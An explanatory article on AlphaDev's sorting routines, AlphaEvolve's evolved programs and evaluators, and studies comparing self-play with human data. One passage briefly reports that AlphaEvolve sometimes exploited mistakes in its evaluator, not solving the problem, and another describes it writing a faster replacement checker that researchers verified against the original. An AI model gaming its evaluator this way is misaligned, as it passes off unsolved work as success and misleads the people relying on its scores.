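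Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, submitted the routines to LLVM under the username marcogelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. In the discussion, the reviewer Louis Dionne described replacing branches as "basically where the improvements come from". Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the lack of branches and the swap move. Sort 4 gained about as much as the others without using the swap move, so "up to 70%" mainly measures how slow the old library code was on random short lists. The benchmark table better measures what AlphaDev added to human knowledge.

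### What the tests established

AlphaDev's checker tried every possible order of three, four or five numbers, including orders with ties. Three numbers have 13 such orders: six with all the numbers different, six with two equal, and one with all three equal. Four numbers have 75, and five have 541.

This is enough to prove that a fixed-length routine sorts correctly, even though far more lists are possible. As Ullrich and Hack explain, these routines contain no constants and can only compare the input values with one another. A routine therefore treats 900, −5, 20 the same way as 3, 1, 2. If it sorts all 13 orders correctly, it sorts every list of three numbers correctly.

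The number of orders grows quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 47,293 for seven, so the developers looked for a faster test. Classic sorting networks have a well-known one, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. Mankowitz and colleagues found that this does not hold for assembly programs in general. They give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. This would have been a false positive, a result that passes the checker but is not what the developers wanted. They proved that the zeros-and-ones test is reliable for programs whose conditional moves meet a certain condition, and restricted AlphaDev to those programs. With this and other changes, AlphaDev saved three instructions on sort 6, two on sort 7 and one on sort 8.

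The test for VarInt was much weaker. This format stores a number as a series of bytes, each with seven bits of the number and one bit that shows whether another byte follows. AlphaDev had to write a routine that converted a series of up to five bytes back into a number, and the checker tried 80 examples chosen to cover common uses. Five bytes can hold 35 bits of data, which allows more than 34 billion combinations. The argument that covers untested lists in sorting does not apply here, because a decoding routine does arithmetic with constants and so can treat one number differently from another.

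Passing the 80 tests shows that the routine decodes those 80 inputs. It may well decode all the others, and Mankowitz and colleagues report no errors, but anyone relying on it would need further evidence, such as a proof or a much larger test. Ullrich and Hack found that a partial test can pass incorrect routines. They used a standard solver to search for a sort 4 routine that had to work on only some of the input orders. The solver found its first program in 23 minutes, and every program it had found by the time limit was wrong.

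### Human review and the library code

The routines that entered libc++ differed from the ones with the best scores. The developers worked out how AlphaDev's assembly programs functioned and rewrote them in C++. For sort 5, they chose a 43-instruction version over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++ code.

marcogelmi submitted the patch in January 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared. The reviewers raised problems that AlphaDev's checker had never tested for. One asked whether the routines would help with other types of data. Gelmi tried a type that holds either an integer or nothing, and found that sorting short lists of it became up to 14% slower on an ARM processor. Another concern was that C++ programmers can supply their own function for deciding which of two items comes first. The new routines call this function more often on average than the old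 ones did, so Gelmi expected them to be slower when the function was complicated. A reviewer also noticed that the patch made unnecessary copies of the function, which the library's existing tests had missed, and asked for a new test.

These problems concern how the routines behave in other people's programs, which the developers had not included in the reward. None of them would have left a list of integers unsorted. The final patch applied only where the reviewers were confident of a benefit. Dionne (2022) accepted it in April, calling it a "no-brainer" now that it was more conservative, and Klauser (2022) added it to the library two days later.

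The code was still in LLVM's source file in May 2026. Sort 3 uses the swap move once and sort 5 uses it three times, while sort 4 is a series of five ordinary conditional swaps. LLVM uses these routines only to sort numbers in plain ascending or descending order, and uses the older branching code for everything else. According to LLVM's change log, maintainers simplified the surrounding code in August 2024, undid the change in September because of a slowdown, and restored the simplification in October. The simplified version was slower for small inputs but fixed an earlier slowdown for larger ones. Ashouri (2024), in *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, proposed a change that would make the compiled sort 3 one instruction shorter, but the May 2026 code does not include it.

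Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev also found a faster routine for hashing, which turns data into a short code for quick lookup. The routine was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and it went into Google's open-source Abseil library.

### Shorter and faster programs by other means

Mankowitz and colleagues also stated that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. They had checked this with a brute-force search that took more than three days. A month after the paper appeared, Neri (2023) published two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches, but it looks up each number's final position in a small table, using instructions that AlphaDev did not have.

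The claim was therefore false as written but true for the instructions AlphaDev could use. Ullrich and Hack confirmed this with their own exhaustive search. They found that the shortest possible sort 3 has 17 instructions, of which three load the numbers from memory, 11 sort them, and three store them again.

Neri also found, more damagingly, that AlphaDev's program was slower than a straightforward C++ routine he wrote, which makes three conditional swaps and which he doubted was original. AlphaDev's program took between 1.07 and 1.29 times as long in his offline tests on two processors, even though his routine compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, AlphaDev's sort 3 beat Neri's best routine when run alone, at 6.7 milliseconds against 7.1, but lost to it inside two common methods for sorting long lists. A simple routine that Ullrich and Hack wrote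 by hand took 6.6 milliseconds. Overall, AlphaDev's sort 3 was about as fast as good human code, and which was faster depended on the processor, the compiler and the surrounding program.

Ullrich and Hack's main contribution was a different way of finding such routines. Their program, which uses no neural network, builds candidates one instruction at a time and tracks what each candidate does to every possible order of the input. It drops any candidate that has lost one of the numbers, has the same effect as another candidate, or can no longer finish within the length limit. It gives priority to candidates that have brought the different orders closer to a single sorted one.

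| Routine | Enumeration on a notebook computer | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 0.097 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Sort 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Sort 5 | 11 minutes | About 1,050 minutes |

These fast times depend on an aggressive rule that also drops candidates that look unpromising, so the search may miss the shortest program. A two-week search without that rule showed that sort 4 cannot be done in fewer instructions than the standard network uses. AlphaDev's tie was therefore the best possible result with those instructions, though AlphaDev had no way of showing this.

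For sort 3, the method found all 5,602 of the shortest programs, and Ullrich and Hack timed every one. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's program ranked 1,494th among all the routines in that test. Length could not be used to tell the fast programs of minimum length from the slow ones, although it had looked like an almost perfect proxy for speed in Mankowitz and colleagues' sample of sort 3 programs.

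These results remove much of the case that learning was needed to find the routines, though Ullrich and Hack had advantages that AlphaDev's developers lacked. They knew which lengths were achievable, and they designed their search specifically for sorting. None of the existing general-purpose methods they tried could produce a routine for four numbers from scratch, so AlphaDev had solved a problem that was hard for the tools of its time. (Mankowitz and colleagues ran their own comparison with random search, which belongs with the other controlled comparisons.)

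The enumeration results do not weaken the case for outcome checks, because Ullrich and Hack's search also keeps or rejects finished programs by running them, without anyone having to judge individual instructions. Two very different searches found programs shorter than the standard human ones because both could test whether a program succeeded. AlphaDev's results are "beyond human" in that they are new and slightly better than the known benchmarks, but they are little evidence of whether it could outperform a good programmer on any larger task.

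### The human inputs

DeepMind's developers did far more to set up the task for AlphaDev than for AlphaZero. They chose short sorting routines because so much other software depends on them. They also decided which processor instructions AlphaDev could use, and this ruled out both of Neri's shorter programs before training began.

The AlphaDev researchers wrote the checker, choosing the test inputs and how to measure speed. The sorting tests fully checked correctness, but the timings used random lists, and real data may already be partly sorted. Gelmi told the LLVM reviewers that the new sort 4 did badly when a benchmark kept repeating the same order, because the processor could then predict the old routine's branches. He thought such data was unrealistic, which is a human judgment about how people use the library.

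AlphaDev learned the routines for three to five numbers starting from an empty program, without any human sorting code. Its developers did write rules to shrink the search. For example, AlphaDev had to read memory locations in order, could read and write each one only once, and could not make two comparisons in a row. For six to eight numbers, the developers also gave it correct but inefficient programs to guide the search.

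Review took more than ten weeks for a few dozen lines of code that had already passed a complete test of correctness. Reviewers could check the routines because they were short enough to read, and one reviewer checked the sorting logic by hand.

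## AlphaEvolve: programs written by language models and scored by evaluators

AlphaDev began with no knowledge of programming and built each routine one instruction at a time. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models that can already program. The models propose changes to a program, and the user supplies a checker, called an evaluator, that scores each new version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

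Two earlier DeepMind systems led up to AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to find ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. The computer scientist Josh Alman told Quanta Magazine (2022) that it was "a very neat result", but he and other specialists expected such systems to complement existing methods, not replace them. AlphaTensor worked only on matrix multiplication, while FunSearch (2023) was more general. Its language model wrote variations on a single Python function of up to 20 lines, and a checker scored them. AlphaEvolve uses more capable models, can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, and needs only thousands of attempts per problem, compared with millions for FunSearch.

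### One round of evolution

The user writes a function that takes a program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. If the goal is to find the largest network with a certain property, for example, the function runs the program, checks that the network it produces has the property, and returns the network's size. The user also provides a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change.

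AlphaEvolve keeps every program it has tried in a database, along with the program's scores. In each round it selects one program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and the user's instructions. A language model returns an edit, which specifies a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, scores the new program and adds it to the database. Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains one version with an accuracy of 79.6% and another with 86.2%, and the model's edit adds layers to the better one and changes its training method.

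The 2025 system used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced most of the ideas, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Scoring a single program can take around 100 hours of computing time, so users can arrange the tests in stages. A new program starts with small, easy tests and moves on to those that need more computing time only if it does well.

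AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs, including some that score lower but work differently. If AlphaEvolve always built on the highest-scoring program, it could get stuck making small changes to one idea.

AlphaEvolve users can also have another language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. This grade is a judgment rather than an outcome check and has the same weaknesses as a human rating, but AlphaEvolve can combine it with scores from running the program.

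### What the language models contribute

AlphaZero's training adjusted its neural network, whereas AlphaEvolve changes only programs. The weights of its language models stay fixed throughout a run, while improved programs accumulate in the database. The models make better suggestions late in a run because their prompts contain better examples.

Evolutionary programming long predates AlphaEvolve, but earlier systems altered programs using handwritten rules. Novikov and colleagues replaced these rules with language models, whose general knowledge comes largely from human writing and code. AlphaEvolve therefore tests whether an evaluator can identify results better than any previously known among suggestions that draw on human knowledge. It provides no evidence that a system could work without human data, as AlphaZero did.

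### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the standard method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Two of the seven products are

- p₁ = a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
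- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂.

Adding them gives a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top right entry of the answer. The other entries combine these products with the remaining five, and the saving comes from this reuse. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

A method of this kind is a list of products. Each product s has three sets of 16 numbers. L gives the amount of each entry of the first matrix that goes into the product, R does the same for the second matrix, and P gives the amount of the product that goes into each entry of the answer. The list is correct if

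Σₛ Lₛ(i) × Rₛ(j) × Pₛ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for every i, j and k from 1 to 16. T is a 16×16×16 table with a 1 wherever entry i times entry j belongs in entry k of the answer, and a 0 everywhere else. It has 4,096 cells, 64 of which contain a 1. A list that reproduces the whole table multiplies every pair of 4×4 matrices correctly, so the checker does not need to try any examples.

The list of products came from a search program that AlphaEvolve improved, not from AlphaEvolve directly. The starting program was a standard numerical search, which begins with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the resulting table closer to T. Over 15 successful edits, AlphaEvolve made many changes, including adding random noise to help the search explore and a penalty for numbers far from an integer or half-integer. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on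 the smallest number of products it reached and how often it reached that number.

A numerical search usually ends with numbers like 0.4998, which give a table close to T but not equal to it. The evaluator therefore rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer so it could check the table exactly. Rounding can make the evaluator miss a valid method that needs a coefficient such as 1/3, but an exact match after rounding cannot be a false positive.

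AlphaEvolve found a list of 48 products. Saving one multiplication in 49 matters mainly because the method also works on larger matrices, which can be split repeatedly into 4×4 grids of blocks. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels of blocks, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁵, about 282 million, to 48⁵, about 255 million. For n×n matrices, the number grows in proportion to n^(log₄ 49), or about n^2.807, with 49 products and n^(log₄ 48), or about n^2.792, with 48. Other methods already had a much lower theoretical exponent, about 2.37, but they are impractical.

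AlphaEvolve also reduced the number of products for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. For instance, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix with 90 products instead of 93. It matched but did not beat the record for 3×3 matrices (23 products) and 5×5 matrices (93).

### Conditions and later versions

Novikov and colleagues claim the first improvement on Strassen's 49 products in 56 years, under several conditions. AlphaTensor had already found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. According to a footnote in *AlphaEvolve*, other methods also use fewer than 49 multiplications, but they cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices, where the entries are themselves matrices, called blocks. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) shows why. Its method uses products that mix entries of both matrices, such as (a₁₁ + b₂₁) × (a₁₂ + b₁₂). Multiplying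 this out gives b₂₁a₁₂, but the correct term is a₁₂b₂₁. These are equal for ordinary numbers but generally not for blocks.

AlphaEvolve's 48 products also used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed them in work first posted in June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve's announcement. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

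(UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹.

Transforming the two matrices, applying the 48-product method and then undoing the transformation gives a different method that still uses 48 products. Dumas and colleagues found a transformation that left only rational coefficients. The new version works in any number system that allows division by 2.

AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), the same mathematicians note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result with complex numbers in November 2024, in a paper on a conventional numerical method. They add that Kaporin's version cannot be rewritten without complex numbers, as Moran, Schwartz and Yuan showed in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with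 the first 48-product method for complex numbers. It lists finding a 47-product method as an unsolved problem and says few people believe 48 is the minimum.

Fewer multiplications do not necessarily make a faster program, because the method also needs additions. The standard method for 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications and 48 additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (September 2026) gives a version that uses 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. This is usually not worthwhile if the entries are single numbers, but it can be faster if they are large blocks, since multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them.

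### Tests on mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find an object with the best possible value of some quantity. It matched the best known object on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. In some of the matches, the known object was probably already the best possible.

Most of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, all touching it and none overlapping. The previous record was 592. It lowered a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. It made a larger gain in packing hexagons into a bigger hexagon, reducing the outer hexagon's side from 4.000 to 3.942. ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, reports that a team using conventional optimisation software beat several of AlphaEvolve's records within weeks.

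*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the larger study, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues including the mathematician Terence Tao (2025), covers 67 problems, including those where AlphaEvolve did badly. The researchers used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, it evolved programs that looked for good objects within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best object found so far. A single reply from a language model could then lead to millions of attempts that each took little compute. In generalizer mode, it had to write a program that worked for many sizes of a problem, which the researchers hoped would reveal a general rule.

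One of the best results in generalizer mode concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The aim is to make such a set as small as possible in a space where the coordinates are whole numbers and arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points in the space. The formula slightly refines the best earlier result. The evaluator had only tested particular primes, so the general claim needed a proof. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote one, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked them by hand.

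AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction was close to one in an existing paper, though nobody had given it that paper. Georgiev and colleagues consider this a good example of AlphaEvolve finding deep structure. But the language model's training data may have included the paper or related work, so the result is weak evidence of independent discovery.

On some problems AlphaEvolve did not match the best published result. For one family of sets related to Kakeya sets, it fell well short of a known construction until the researchers told it how small the set could be. It also struggled when small improvements to a program did not produce slightly better scores. It was better at finding examples than at proving that no better example exists, so it could often improve only one of the two bounds on an answer. Finding 593 spheres, for instance, shows that at least 593 fit but leaves open whether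 594 would.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, where the difficulty is combining standard ideas in the right way. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Other kinds of AI system have since gone further. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model resolved or advanced ten longstanding problems, in one case by disproving Connes's rigidity conjecture.

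### Uses at Google

Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering projects. In the first, AlphaEvolve improved the way Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. A computer can run out of processor capacity while much of its memory is free, or the other way round, which leaves the free part unusable. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the computers that could take a job:

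score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c).

Here c is the share of a computer's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job would use half the free processor capacity on either of two computers. It would also use half the free memory on the first, which scores −3, but only an eighth of the free memory on the second, which scores −4.875. The first computer is preferable because its processor and memory will fill up together.

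The evaluator was a simulator that used records of past jobs, so its score was a proxy for performance in the real data centres. Engineers tested the formula on recent jobs that AlphaEvolve had not used, and measured its performance again after deploying it across all the data centres. It recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. A bad formula would have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to a computer unable to run it, because the scheduler had already excluded those computers.

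In the second project, AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a low-level program, that multiplies large matrices when training Gemini. It changed how the kernel divides the matrices into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average than the version experts had tuned and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of months. AlphaEvolve therefore slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on.

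In the third project, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPU chips. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. In the fourth project, AlphaEvolve made a kernel for attention, a central calculation in language models, 32% faster. The tests compared the new code with the old on random inputs and could have missed a rare error, so human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

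In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many later uses, including these:

| Use | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning the flow of power through electricity grids | A model found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less unnecessary writing of data |
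| Simulating molecules on a quantum computer | Circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |
| Training an AI model at Klarna | Twice as fast |

The company also reports that it regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing new TPUs, and that one proposed circuit went directly into the next generation. These figures come only from Google DeepMind, and its account does not describe the tests behind them. Two customers, PacBio and Schrödinger, praise the results in quotations the company selected. The results are plausible given the earlier projects, but outsiders cannot check them as they can check the 48 products.

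### Ernest Davis's doubts

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed AlphaEvolve soon after its announcement in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He was impressed by the range of problems it could handle, the gains at Google and the drop from millions of attempts to thousands, but he doubted that the 48-product method had much value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so he pointed out that the method could need from 50 to 144 multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers, more than Strassen's 49. Dumas and colleagues' version without complex numbers answers this objection. Davis's wider doubt about practical value is still partly justified, given the number of additions the method requires.

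Davis also questioned whether the mathematical results mattered, and had not yet seen any experts excited by them. The number of spheres that fit around a central one in 11 dimensions could still be as high as 868, so raising the lower bound from 592 to 593 closes little of the gap. The 67-problem study partly answers this doubt, since two of AlphaEvolve's constructions led Tao to write separate papers. In one case, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated to analyse easily, and the mathematicians found a better one by simplifying it.

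Another complaint was that DeepMind had not published the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to set a record, or the time and computing power it had used. Georgiev and colleagues later published much of this information. They report failures as well as successes, and estimate that setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. Beating the published record on one fairly easy problem cost a few dollars in calls to a cheap language model.

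Davis's objection that nobody outside Google could use the system no longer applies, because Google Cloud offers it as a service and there are open-source alternatives. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Davis was also puzzled by the claim that AlphaEvolve could work in any programming language, because Davis had found no experiments outside Python. In the chip project, however, AlphaEvolve made its changes in Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

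It is harder to tell how well AlphaEvolve works without expert help. Davis suspected that choosing the right values for its many settings might take a lot of skill and experimentation. Georgiev and colleagues partly confirm this, reporting that they got better at using AlphaEvolve with practice and that it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

### The human inputs

AlphaEvolve can work only on tasks that a program can score, which rules out any task that needs a person to run an experiment. People still decide which of the remaining tasks are worth doing. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records in the first study, and advised on how to formulate them.

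Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. One problem in the 67-problem study was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting how many touch, because a count gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer together. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited mistakes in an evaluator instead of solving the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts in various subjects spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours, perhaps because their problems already had precise mathematical definitions.

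The starting material includes the first program, any advice or research papers in the prompt, and everything the language models learned in training. People can influence the result through small choices in this material. In the matrix project, the researchers had already chosen to use complex numbers in the code that AlphaEvolve started from. For some other matrix sizes, they got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

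How much review a result needs depends on how much the checker leaves untested. The 48 products need no review to establish that they are correct, but experts had to rule out errors in the faster attention kernel on untested inputs. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a case in which AlphaEvolve rewrote the checker itself. The paper studies how to divide a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Getting within a factor of 0.9883 of the best division was already known to be, in general, as hard as a large class of problems thought to have no fast solution. AlphaEvolve found a 19-node network that, when inserted into a standard proof, tightened this figure to 0.987.

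Checking such networks was slow, so AlphaEvolve also developed a checker that was 10,000 times faster, which made it possible to search much larger networks. An error in the new checker could have let through a network that did not support the theorem, so Nagda and colleagues used it only during the search and verified the final networks with the original checker.

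## Controlled comparisons: what human data, search and evolution contributed

AlphaZero, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve each combined a checker, a search method and some human knowledge, so their results alone do not show which of these mattered. Researchers have tested this by changing one component and keeping the others as similar as they could.

### Go with and without human games

To find out what self-play added to AlphaGo Zero, its developers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of games by strong human players. The human-trained program played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. Evidently, the best move and the expert's move differ often enough that a program can beat another that predicts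 experts' moves better.

This comparison does not test whether human games make a useful starting point, because the human-trained network did no self-play afterwards. AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, is better evidence. AlphaGo Master used the same network design, reinforcement learning method and search, but it started from human games and received input features that people had designed. AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11. The match cannot separate the effect of the human games from that of the features, but it shows that a program could reach a higher level without either.

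In separate tests by the developers, switching to a newer type of network layer and merging the policy and value networks each raised the program's rating by about 600 points. Part of AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol therefore came from a better network rather than from giving up human games.

### StarCraft and the problem of exploration

DeepMind's AlphaStar needed human games to learn StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. The imitating network was already better than 84% of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning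 against other versions of itself raised this to 99.8%.

Human games also shaped the reinforcement learning. A penalty discouraged AlphaStar from drifting too far from the imitating network, and an extra reward encouraged it to follow build orders from human games. A version trained without any human data was much weaker than the network that had only imitated people.

The winner of a StarCraft game is as easy to check as the winner of a Go game, but strategies worth rewarding are harder to find. Two Go players who make random legal moves still finish the game, and one of them wins. A StarCraft strategy may take thousands of coordinated actions to succeed, and random actions almost never produce one. AlphaZero could also use the rules to look ahead before every move, while AlphaStar chose its actions without a tree search. The experiment therefore shows that AlphaStar's training method needed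 human games at the scale DeepMind used, but not whether another method could do without them.

### Why self-play suits some games and fails in others

Go and StarCraft matches between two players have one thing in common: whatever one side gains, the other loses. Suppose the first player scores u(x, y) when the players use strategies x and y, and the second player scores −u(x, y). The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, says that

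max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

Suppose self-play settles on a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing its own. The first player's strategy then scores at least v against every possible opponent. An opponent with unfamiliar human habits cannot push the score below v, so the program does not need to know anything about people. (Real training only approximates such a pair of strategies, so real programs can have exploitable gaps.)

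This guarantee no longer holds when the players share a goal. For example, suppose two people walking towards each other in a corridor both score 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. They pass if both keep left or both keep right. A program trained by self-play will settle on one side and score 1 every time with its own copy. If it settles on the right and everyone else keeps left, it will score 0 with every person it meets. The checker counts passes correctly throughout training, but success with a copy is a poor proxy for success with people.

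The board game Diplomacy tests this with seven players, who write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Each player is trying to win but usually needs allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA without human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced a program whose strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had started from human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play in full Diplomacy.

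This is close to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of game, because the board, the pieces and most of the algorithm stayed the same. In 2022, members of the same group trained a follow-up program, Diplodocus, by self-play while keeping its play close to a model of human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus both had a higher average score than any other participant who played more than two games.

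In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and score points together by making and serving onion soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version with five kitchen layouts. They trained some programs by self-play and others with a partner that imitated recorded human players. The self-play programs did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but they did significantly worse with a simulated human partner than the programs trained with human imitators. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

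A program can also learn to work well with people without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used self-play to produce a varied set of partners, including half-trained ones that played badly, and then trained a new program with all of them. It scored higher with people than a program that had trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it as a partner. Its training had forced it to adapt to whatever its partner did. This may work less well where conventions are more arbitrary than in the study's kitchen game, as they are in language, since practising with a varied set of invented languages would not teach anyone what English words mean.

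### AlphaDev against random changes

AlphaDev's developers tested the contribution of its learned search by replacing it. Mankowitz and colleagues built a variant, AlphaDev-S, that makes random changes to a program, such as adding an instruction, swapping two or altering one. After each change it calculates

cost = error in sorting + α × program length,

where α sets the importance of length, and it usually keeps the change if the cost has fallen. AlphaDev-S had the same instructions, the same rules against useless moves and the same tests of correctness as AlphaDev, with at least as much computing power and time. The developers ran it from a "cold" start, with an empty program, and from a "warm" start, with a correct and nearly optimal sorting routine.

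| Method | Fixed-length routines | Variable-length routines |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev, from an empty program | Matched or beat the human benchmarks | Fastest routines in the comparison |
| AlphaDev-S, cold start | Found no working routine | Found no working routine |
| AlphaDev-S, warm start | As short as AlphaDev's, found in less time | Correct, but slower than AlphaDev's |

In the worst case, AlphaDev-S examined 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev examined 12 million. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that random changes kept AlphaDev-S close to its starting point. When it started from an empty program, it never reached a correct one, and when it started from a good program, it rarely reached one that worked differently. AlphaDev could use its value predictions to recognize that an unfinished program was promising.

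For the variable-length routines, however, the two systems differed in both search method and reward. AlphaDev trained on measured speed. Timing every random change would have taken AlphaDev-S too long, so it was optimized for short programs, and the developers timed the correct ones afterwards. Length was a poor guide to speed for VarSort4 and VarSort5, so some of AlphaDev's advantage on those routines may come from its better reward. The advantage is still real, because AlphaDev's network made that reward practical by predicting running times, but it is weaker evidence about which method searches better.

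The cold-start failures also do not show that finding a sorting routine from scratch requires learning. Ullrich and Hack's faster enumeration used human knowledge of sorting in place of learning.

### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. The two test problems were finding ways to multiply matrices using few individual multiplications and fitting spheres around a central sphere.

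| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Problems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the language model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Context | Left out explicit background on the problem | Both |
| Evolved instructions | Stopped the language model from revising its own prompts | Matrices |
| Whole-file changes | Changed only the function that scores errors during the numerical search | Matrices |
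| Larger model | Used a single small language model | Matrices |

Every removal made the results significantly worse. But the developers published these results only as curves averaged over several targets, with three runs per version, and AlphaEvolve had already set records on both problems. The experiment also doesn't show whether a much simpler way of reusing earlier programs would have worked as well as AlphaEvolve's database.

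The larger study by Georgiev and colleagues found more mixed results for the language models. On a fairly easy problem about inequalities, they compared 50 runs using a cheap model with 20 using a better one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but cost less overall, because its price was about 15 times lower for input text and 30 times lower for output text. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the best models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models produced different ideas.

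### Simple sampling as a rival to evolution

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* whether elaborate evolution was needed. One of their two baselines, repeated sampling, asks a language model for many independent programs and uses the checker to pick the best. The other, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, puts three that ran successfully into the next prompt, and repeats this for ten rounds before starting again. It picks the three at random, so it doesn't use the scores until the end.

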